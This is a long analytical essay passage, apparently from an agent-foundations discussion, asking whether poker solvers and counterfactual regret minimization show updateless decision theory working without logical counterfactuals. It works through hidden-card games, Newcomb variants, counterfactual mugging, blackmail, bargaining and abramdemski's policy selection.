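Suppose that B's guess for a hidden card is fixed at some positive number *g*. With a low card, A loses *g*² by hiding it and nothing by showing it, so she should show it. Judged from before the deal, her expected loss is

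(1/2) × *g*² + (1/2) × (1 − *r*) × *g*²,

which is lowest at *r* = 1. The two ways of judging the choice agree again, and both recommend the policy that costs her 50 cents once B has adjusted to it. A would therefore gain nothing by ignoring her card if she still treated B's guess as fixed.

She needs to take into account that B's guess, *g*, depends on *r*. Raising *r* slightly has two effects. With *g* fixed, it reduces her expected loss at a rate of *g*²/2, because she shows more of her low cards. But it also makes a hidden card more suspicious, so B guesses higher, which increases her expected loss at a rate of *g*². The second effect is always twice as large as the first. At *r* = 0, for example, the first lowers her expected loss by 0.125 per unit of *r* and the second raises it by 0.25.

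Counterfactual regret minimization counts only what A saves by showing a low card. Suppose A starts by showing half of her low cards and B starts by guessing 1/2. When A has a low card, the counterfactual value of hiding it is 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125, the value of showing it is 0, and the value of her current mixture is −0.0625. The regret is +0.0625 for showing and −0.0625 for hiding, so A shows every low card from the second iteration on. She never goes back to hiding, because no guess by B can make it better than showing. After ten iterations, her average policy shows 95% of low cards. B's best reply to that policy is to guess about 0.95, which makes A's expected loss about 48 cents.

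Starting A at the best policy doesn't help. If she begins by hiding every card, showing has a regret of +0.125 after one iteration, and she switches to it completely.

The algorithm is working correctly. Showing every low card was A's best response to the guesses that B actually made. Self-play is moving towards an equilibrium, and A loses 50 cents in every equilibrium of this game. She can't hide low cards in equilibrium if B's guess is positive, and B's guess can't be zero, because A would then hide all her high cards.

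### Commitment value outside zero-sum games

The commitment value of a game is what a player can secure by fixing a policy that the others know and respond to. A's is a loss of 25 cents, so *Embedded Agency* says that she would want to commit visibly, before the game, to not showing her card.

In a two-player zero-sum game, commitment gives A no advantage over equilibrium, but the hidden-card game is not zero-sum. When the card is low, both players lose *g*², so both want the guess to be 0. When it is high, A wants a low guess and B wants a high one. Both players therefore want B to know when the card is low, but if A always tells him, he also learns when it is high.

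A player who can commit does at least as well as in any equilibrium, provided that the other player breaks ties in her favour. She can always commit to her equilibrium policy, and the other player's equilibrium reply is still one of his best replies to it. In this game, commitment saves A 25 cents. In equilibrium, B always knows the card and loses nothing, but if A commits to hiding it, B has to guess 1/2 and loses 25 cents.

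The difference also matters for search over public beliefs, which treats the players' policies as if the players had announced them. If the players of the hidden-card game announced their policies, A would say that she never shows a card, B would guess 1/2, and A would lose 25 cents instead of 50.

To find the best policy to commit to, an algorithm has to compare different values of *r*, taking into account B's reply to each. Self-play never makes this comparison, but a program could do it with two nested loops. The inner loop would work out B's reply to a proposed policy, and the outer loop would adjust the policy based on the result. In the hidden-card game, lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces A's loss from 0.333 to 0.3125, and the outer loop would keep lowering *r* until it reached 0.

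If B has only a few possible replies, the program can consider them one at a time. For each reply, it finds A's best policy among those that would make B choose that reply, then keeps the best of these policies. Suppose B may state only 0, 1/2 or 1. When he sees no card, he states 1/2 if *r* is at most 2/3 and 1 if *r* is higher.

| B's guess when he sees no card | Values of *r* that lead to it | A's expected loss | Lowest loss |
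|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 | (2 − *r*)/8 | 1/6, at *r* = 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 to 1 | (2 − *r*)/2 | 1/2, at *r* = 1 |

A should now show two thirds of her low cards, or slightly fewer to ensure that B says 1/2. She then loses about 17 cents on average. If she thought B could state any probability, she would hide every card and lose 25 cents. A therefore needs the right model of how B responds to choose the best commitment. Self-play leads to *r* = 1 and a loss of 50 cents in both versions.

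### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes and may take one or both. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. The prediction has already been made when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the second, but agents who take both find the second box empty.

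A game tree can represent this problem if the predictor simulates the agent. The agent first decides in the simulation, which determines whether the second box is full, and then decides again in reality without knowing which decision is which. An agent who takes one box with probability *q* gets

*q* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000

on average, so the best policy is always to take one. A regret minimizer would find this policy. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 at the simulated decision and loses $1,000 at the real one, and the program adds the two because they belong to the same information set.

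Unlike in the mugging, both decisions lie on the same path, so recall fails as it does for the driver who can't tell one exit from the next. Tewolde and colleagues list simulation by another agent among the reasons AI systems might face such games, since the real system generally won't have access to what its simulated copy knew. They show that finding the best policy is NP-hard without perfect recall, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Local standards, which require only that the player wouldn't want to change her action at any single decision, are easier to meet, but policies that meet them may fall short of the best one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that researchers have studied regret matching extensively in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, but understand little about how different algorithms perform in a class of multiplayer games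 closely related to imperfect-recall problems.

In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor, a 2010 variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent rather than the predictor has enough computing power to simulate the other completely. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent works out the prediction, treats it as fixed, and takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning without a simulation, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and might have done better with less computing power.

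cousin_it says that the tree model can't capture this problem at all, because logical uncertainty is the whole point of it. If the tree treats the prediction as a chance event, a solver takes both boxes whatever the agent has found out. If the tree uses a simulated decision, it describes a predictor with computing power that this one doesn't have.

A commenter called lackofcheese nevertheless proposed a tree in which the agent has one information set for each prediction it might discover. This gives the agent four deterministic policies. The commenter did not specify what the predictor would expect of an agent whose choice depends on the prediction. In the table, *x* and *y* are the unknown probabilities that the predictor would expect such an agent to take one box.

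| If the agent finds that the predictor expects one box | If the agent finds that it expects both | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | $1,000,000 × *x* + $1,000 × (1 − *x*) |
| Takes both | Takes one | $1,001,000 × *y* |

Always taking one box is the best policy unless *y* is above 1000/1001. cousin_it objected that one has to deal with logical uncertainty directly instead of drawing a diagram that leaves it unspecified. lackofcheese agreed that, although a given diagram has an uncontroversial best policy, one still needs a theory for choosing which diagram to draw. This tree makes the prediction depend on the agent's policy, but the difficulty in the original problem is that the agent has calculated the prediction and no longer thinks it depends on anything.

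An agent that chooses by searching for proofs may prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000 and that taking one brings nothing, as the discussion under cousin_it's post explains. The second statement is true only because the agent never takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returned Low had the same problem.

A policy also leaves out how an agent arrives at its choice. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program for a limited number of steps and expects it to take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. Two programs that both take one box have the same policy, but if only one finishes in time, only that one finds the million dollars. A game tree gives them the same payoff because it doesn't represent how long they take to decide.

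### A logical coin

Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to a player who would have handed over the $100 for an even digit.

One can draw the same tree as for the ordinary mugging, with a chance move for the digit. If the probability of an odd digit is *z*, paying is worth

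10,000 × *z* − 100 × (1 − *z*),

which is positive as long as *z* is above 1/101. A solver that uses *z* = 1/2 therefore pays. But if the program calculates the digit itself, *z* is 0, every iteration follows the even branch, and it learns to refuse. The rules of poker tell a solver how likely each card is. Nothing in the rules of this game says what *z* should be.

lackofcheese suggested a tree with even odds for this problem too. cousin_it agreed that it gave the right answer, but objected that it didn't explain what a "logical prior", a probability distribution over mathematical facts, would be. One of the two branches contradicts itself. In the branch where the digit is odd, there is no telling whether a second method of calculating pi would give the same odd digit or something else entirely.

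*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) asks whether an agent should keep such a prior after it has learned the answer. Someone who thinks the millionth digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even would want to program an AI to pay Omega later, even if the AI has seen a proof that the digit is even. But to an AI that has seen the proof, Omega would seem to be demanding money because 2 + 2 = 4. The post suggests that the programmer may have to build in a fixed prior over mathematical statements. One commenter thought the AI should not pay. He argued that an agent learns from a coin toss which of its possible worlds it is in, but learns from a proof something about all of them, so it may have to value every policy differently.

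Omega also has to determine what the player would do if the digit were different. Nesov proposes doing this by altering her program. Suppose she pays only if she calculates that the digit is odd, and Omega asks about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Her unaltered program pays. To find out what she would do with an even digit, Omega replaces the result of her calculation with "even" and runs the altered program. It refuses, so she doesn't get the $10,000.

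A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if the 10,001st digit of pi were even, because Omega's conclusion depends on how it makes the change, and a player who knew Omega's method could rewrite her program to produce whatever answer earns the reward. Nesov replied that it is fairly easy to trace the influence of a remote fact like this digit through a program, but much harder to change a fact such as whether 1 is even, because it affects so much else. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) runs into the same difficulty. It tries rating mathematical theories by how many randomly chosen consistency requirements they meet, but leaves unresolved how Omega would evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

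The commenter also described a version with a definite answer, in which Omega asks only what the player would do if *told* that the digit was even. Omega can find out by giving her program that message. A game tree can represent this version with a single information set for the message, as long as the player doesn't check whether the message is true. If she can calculate the digit herself, she will notice when the message is false and know that Omega is only testing her. The information set then splits in two, and with *z* = 1/2 the solver's best policy is to pay when the message is false and refuse when it is true, for an expected gain of $5,000.

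## Whether poker solvers show updatelessness without logical counterfactuals

When someone predicts a player's choice, a solver finds the updateless answer only if the person who drew the game tree made the prediction depend on that choice. This matters for a tempting argument that poker programs have already shown updateless choice working without any theory of logical counterfactuals. The argument has three premises:

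1. Updateless choice means choosing a whole policy by its value before any observation.
2. Poker solvers choose whole policies in this way.
3. Poker solvers use no logical counterfactuals.

If all three premises are true, updateless choice can work without logical counterfactuals. This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have stated it in full, but each part has supporters. Soares and Fallenstein call any decision theory that selects policies "updateless". Moravčík and colleagues write that competitive programs for games with hidden information typically reason about the entire game and produce a complete strategy before play. The third premise follows from how the algorithms work.

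The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* comes close to the conclusion by treating updatelessness and the theory of counterfactuals as separate dimensions of a decision theory. But it adds that an agent still needs correct counterfactuals to decide what to commit to, for example when it faces a similar but not identical agent.

### Acting against an updated judgement

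A solver that outputs probabilities for every hand seems to fit Soares and Fallenstein's definition. But so would almost any planner, because in ordinary problems the best policy tells the agent to do whatever looks best at each point.

The theory is distinctive only where the best policy prescribes something else. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses an extreme case, adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent, and the agent can see a live bomb inside. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there if he expected the agent to take the right-hand box on seeing it, and would otherwise have left the box empty. He makes one mistake in 10^24 cases. Let *c* be the harm of cleaning and *D* the harm of burning to death.

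| Policy on seeing the bomb | Expected harm before the prediction | Harm once the agent sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right-hand box | Almost exactly *c* | *c* |
| Take the left-hand box | *D* ÷ 10^24 | *D* |

If *D* is less than 10^24 times *c*, an updateless agent takes the left-hand box and burns. The columns give different results because the chance of seeing the bomb depends on the policy. That chance is nearly 1 for an agent that would take the right-hand box and 1 in 10^24 for an agent that would take the left. When Ruth decided whether to call with her middling pair, the corresponding factor was the same for calling and folding.

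According to the post, MacAskill regards this recommendation as a decisive objection to the theory. The post replies that the agent is keeping a commitment it would have been glad to make in advance, whether or not one calls that rational.

Equilibrium play in two-player poker never requires a program to act against its updated beliefs, because its bluffs do no worse than checking against an equilibrium opponent. Poker therefore shows that programs can compute whole policies, but not that they would keep to a policy when another action looked better given their updated beliefs. They could have that disposition without ever having occasion to show it, just as someone can be reliable about promises without ever having had a reason to break one. Finding out requires looking at what solvers do when the policy and the updated beliefs conflict. In the small games with predictors, that depended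 on how someone had drawn the game tree.

### How solvers arrive at their policies

A poker program has to work out how to play many possible hands together, but that is different from ranking whole policies. Counterfactual regret minimization makes many local adjustments, treating the opponent's policy as fixed. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, these adjustments lead towards the best policy to commit to, but in other games they don't always do so.

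In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail problem, for example, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he expects the agent to pay, so an agent that would refuse loses nothing. Suppose a solver plays both sides, and each side starts by choosing between its two options with equal probability. The table shows the rates in each iteration and the accumulated regrets after it, in millions of dollars.

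| Iteration | Agent pays | Researcher releases virus | Regret: pay | Regret: release | Regret: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +12.5 | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +12.5 | +87.5 | +12.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | +12.5 | +100 | −75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +12.5 | +100 | −175 |

The agent learns to pay because it loses less by paying than by refusing once the virus is out. The researcher then learns to release the virus, and does so every time from the fourth iteration on. Evaluating policies from before the researcher's move wouldn't help the agent. If the researcher releases the virus with a fixed probability *d*, the agent loses 100*d* on average with a policy of paying and 150*d* with a policy of refusing. Refusing is better only if the comparison allows *d* to fall when the agent's policy is to refuse, and the algorithm never makes that comparison.

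If the game were zero-sum, the researcher would gain 150 whenever the agent refused. He would release the virus whatever he expected the agent to do, and a commitment to refuse would only raise the agent's loss from 100 to 150. This is why poker solvers can ignore the value of commitment without losing anything.

The strongest argument for calling solvers updateless is that they look for the policy with the highest guaranteed value, and by that standard, planning before the deal changes how a player plays a losing hand. One could call this updateless choice in a wider sense. But the theory Wei Dai proposed ranks policies by expected value, which removes this difference in play.

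### What the rules of poker supply

Poker solvers use no logical counterfactuals. Despite its name, counterfactual regret minimization does not calculate what would happen if the solver's code returned a different output.

Solvers can do without logical counterfactuals because the rules of poker give them a function from each pair of policies to an expected payoff. A program can therefore calculate what would happen if a player bluffed more often without supposing anything contradictory. As abramdemski (2017) points out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, someone outside a decision problem can treat it as a function and see what happens when different agents are put in. An agent inside the problem has no such function, because its own code is one of the facts about the world, and this makes the solvers' example less encouraging for the argument.

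Soares and Fallenstein describe how much an agent would otherwise have to work out. An accurate description of the world doesn't include "the agent's action" as a basic object, only transistors whose combined behaviour amounts to an action. Some actions take more calculation than others, and the agent might overheat. A theory based on logical counterfactuals would also have to recognize the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even if it is disguised or written in a different programming language. Soares and Fallenstein take the sets of possible actions and observations as given and set aside the problem of identifying them.

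The problem of logical counterfactuals does not arise in poker. The rules list the legal actions, the game tree does not include the program's code, and the size of the pot does not depend on how the program calculated its bet.

An opponent could still be running the same code. Suppose two copies of a solver play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gains 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and the other gains nothing. A solver treats the other copy's probability of cooperating, *p*, as fixed. Cooperating then gains 2*p* on average and defecting gains 2*p* + 1, so the solver learns to defect. Both copies therefore gain 1. They could each have gained 2, because identical deterministic programs always make the same choice and so would have cooperated together.

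The same assumption does no harm in poker. If two exact copies of a program play heads-up and take turns in each seat, both average zero whatever policy the program uses, so every policy would have the same value under a logical counterfactual. The program instead treats its opponent as independent, which lets it find a policy that is hard for anyone to beat. Poker solvers can therefore avoid the problem of logical counterfactuals without solving it, because of the kind of game they play.

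### Drawing the tree for other problems

A defender could answer that most real situations are like poker in the relevant way. Farina (2024) says in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, lecture notes for an MIT course, that game trees with hidden information represent "an ample majority" of real-world strategic interactions, including negotiations and auctions. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies can be represented this way. If both copies' decisions belong to one information set and *q* is the probability of cooperating, each copy's expected gain is 1 + *q*, so the best policy is always to cooperate. cousin_it thought a program that solved such problems automatically would be easy to write but of little scientific value, because game trees are a well-known idea.

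The difficulty is knowing which game tree to give the solver. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent matched the agent only 70% of the time, the two values would be reversed, and the agent should defect. A solver can do this arithmetic, but someone has to supply the percentage. Soares and Fallenstein say that working out such partial connections is harder than detecting perfect copies. A theory of logical counterfactuals was meant to work out these connections, but with a solver the modeller has to do it beforehand.

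Negotiations are also rarely zero-sum, so self-play may miss the best commitment even in the right game tree. The search can also become too large. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* notes that the number of decision points a public belief state must cover grows exponentially with the number of bits of private information. Two private cards allow 1,326 possible hands, or about ten bits. Forty bits would allow more than a trillion private situations. If nothing is public, the search has to solve the entire game.

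An agent can also compare policies without supposing a contradiction, for example by letting its code vary along with its policy. An agent that turns left can consider turning right by supposing that its programmers wrote different code, which is possible. But the world may then differ in other ways too. Suppose the agent has learned that left is worth 10 and right is worth 5, and would turn right only if its programmers had built in an odd exception. If programmers who do that mostly work in places where right is worth 100, the agent may conclude that it should turn right, although it would get only 5 by doing so.

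abramdemski prefers to have the agent choose from an early state of belief, before it has worked out what it will do. It can then ask what to expect if its policy turns out to be one thing or another, much as it would reason from any other piece of evidence. On this view, there is no single correct theory of counterfactuals. Each amount of calculation gives a different way of treating the problem as a function, and some of these have most of the properties people want from counterfactuals. A poker solver doesn't have to choose among them, because the rules determine the payoffs however much it has calculated.

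### Revising a policy after more calculation

In abramdemski's proposal, the agent runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. The longer the market runs, the more mathematics its probabilities reflect. An agent with time for *n* steps pauses after a much smaller number, *f*(*n*), such as log *n*. It uses its beliefs at that point to pick a policy, here a program that turns its later beliefs into an action. It then runs the market to step *n* and applies the policy. Occasionally it picks a policy at random, so it learns the results of policies it doesn't favour.

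The choice of *f* determines what the agent is updateless about. Suppose Omega's logical coin, such as a digit of pi, takes 500 steps to calculate, and the agent has time for a million. If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, the agent picks its policy after about 20 steps, when it can't yet know the digit, and it should decide to pay. If *f* is the square root, it picks after 1,000 steps, when it may already know that paying would only cost it money. These numbers are only illustrative, because abramdemski's results concern the policies that agents converge to as *n* grows, and beliefs after 20 steps would be nearly worthless.

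The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, provided that the agent picks its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice. The agent can later calculate the prediction, but its policy is already to take one box regardless. abramdemski also considers a predictor that fills the second box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. The best policy is then to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. With the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1 million, this earns nearly $50 more on average than always taking one box.

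Poker programs that solve subgames also make a rough plan early and calculate more later. abramdemski does not discuss poker, so the comparison in the table is an interpretation that comes from neither literature.

| | Safe subgame solving | Early policy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | Compute a rough blueprint | Form rough beliefs and pick a policy |
| Later stage | Compute a finer policy for the part of the game reached | Calculate further and apply the policy |
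| What limits the later stage | Caps on what each of the opponent's hands may earn | The policy, which fixes how to use later beliefs |
| Danger without the limit | The opponent can exploit the finer policy | The agent works out the prediction and takes both boxes |
| Danger if the early stage is poor | The caps let the opponent earn too much | The agent commits itself to a foolish policy |

In both cases, further calculation can do harm when it treats as fixed something that depends on the agent's policy. Unsafe subgame solving treats the opponent's earlier play as fixed, and the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor treats the prediction as fixed.

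The two methods differ in how much the early stage settles. Libratus can completely replace the blueprint's actions as long as it respects the caps. Brown and colleagues describe this nested solving as the key breakthrough behind superhuman play. abramdemski's agent can't change its policy after picking one. The policy might include looking for better policies and imitating them, but nothing guarantees this. abramdemski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use while staying consistent with its earlier choices, but doubts that this approach will produce one.

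Libratus can revise its play because the game and the aim of low exploitability stay the same throughout, and nobody's behaviour depends on how much the program has calculated. Its later calculations are only postponed work that it would otherwise have done before the first hand. With a logical coin, however, a policy of paying looks worthwhile before the agent calculates the digit and wasteful afterwards, and the agent has no rule like a cap for choosing between these judgements.

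Safe subgame solving may still suggest an approach in which the early stage limits how bad the outcome can be and leaves the rest of the policy to later calculation. In poker, that limit is a cap on the opponent's gains. Blackmail and bargaining would need a different limit, because both sides can lose and the aim is no longer to hold down the other side's gains.

abramdemski also describes a problem, Troll Bridge, that policy selection probably fails however one chooses *f*. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 5 by staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if it crosses while it is making one of its random choices. The agent should therefore cross whenever it isn't choosing at random. But suppose it had a proof that crossing brings 0. It would then cross only at random, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed bring 0. The agent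 can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing brings 0, and stays where it is.

With a slower-growing *f*, the agent still finds this proof, only later. abramdemski had not checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano commented that he didn't believe it, though he had not thought about it carefully. If the argument is sound, an agent that chooses its policy early still needs a better account of what follows from its own choices. Poker can't test this, because a player's reasons for an action don't affect the payoffs.

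### Learning against commitment

A slower-growing *f* lets the agent pay even when the logical coin is easy to calculate, but the agent then chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. abramdemski calls this a real trade-off and offers no principle for choosing *f*. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could add a stage, in which it uses its very early beliefs to decide how to choose the policy from somewhat later ones.

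Martín Soto replied under abramdemski's post that more stages give more protection against learning too much, but also lead to more silly decisions at the earliest stage. An agent has learned too little if its beliefs are still chaotic, and too much if it already knows the facts it should have been updateless about. Soto concluded that no method can avoid both dangers in every case, because the agent would need to know in advance exactly which information to use. It could find that out by thinking for a long time, but it would learn the information in the process.

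A bargaining game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev (2011) shows how learning can leave an agent worse off. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives her own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is its best response to 9.

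Suppose the agent could fix on 5 before predicting. A human who worked this out would also write 5, and the agent would get $5. If she wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing. If *p* is the chance that she works it out, fixing on 5 is worth 5*p* dollars. Predicting and adapting is worth $1, so fixing on 5 is better if *p* is above 1/5. But the agent has to estimate *p* before it learns how she will choose. And if two agents each fixed on 6, both would get nothing.

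A player in two-player zero-sum poker doesn't face this choice, because committing first gives neither side an advantage over equilibrium. A program can therefore calculate for as long as time allows, if it solves subgames safely. The success of poker solvers is not evidence that agents can avoid Soto's trade-off in other games.

Despite this trade-off, an updateless agent can still learn anything, but it uses its early beliefs to choose how its actions will depend on what it learns. Stuart Armstrong suggested under abramdemski's post that the agent in the mugging could commit to ignoring the coin. abramdemski agreed that this works there, but pointed out that one can't sort all information into facts to ignore and facts to use. A policy is more general because it specifies a response to every fact.

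Soto's argument concerns a method that would work for every possible starting belief, and he allows that some practical rules for choosing *f* may tend to work well in the actual world. abramdemski likewise thinks it better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An agent that is too updateless might give up control to beings that don't exist, and one that updates too readily might miss chances to cooperate.

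### Whether the idea will last

Defenders of updatelessness can fairly say that policy selection can proceed without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Causal decision theory modified to select policies, for example, handles ordinary blackmail without one. abramdemski's proposal adds a precise way to make an agent more or less updateless. People can also accept the idea while disagreeing about what is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that someone who thinks it irrational to take the box with the bomb can still agree that an agent would have wanted to commit to taking it. The post doesn't favour this framing, but says it gives the same practical advice.

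Critics can fairly say that poker adds little to this case. The minimax theorem and regret minimization explain what the solvers do in two-player games, and neither relies on updateless decision theory. Game theorists also have their own account of commitment for games where committing helps a player. Updateless decision theory adds the claim that an agent should act as if it had made a commitment it never made, even when the commitment concerns facts it could have calculated, and poker gives no reason to accept that claim.

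Poker doesn't count against it either. The solver in the blackmail game pays because it treats the researcher's behaviour as fixed, which is the mistake that policy selection is supposed to prevent. The idea that an agent should compare whole policies, and allow for how others respond to them, seems likely to last, whatever it is called. Updatelessness about mathematics is much less secure, because it depends on choosing a stopping point, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing one.
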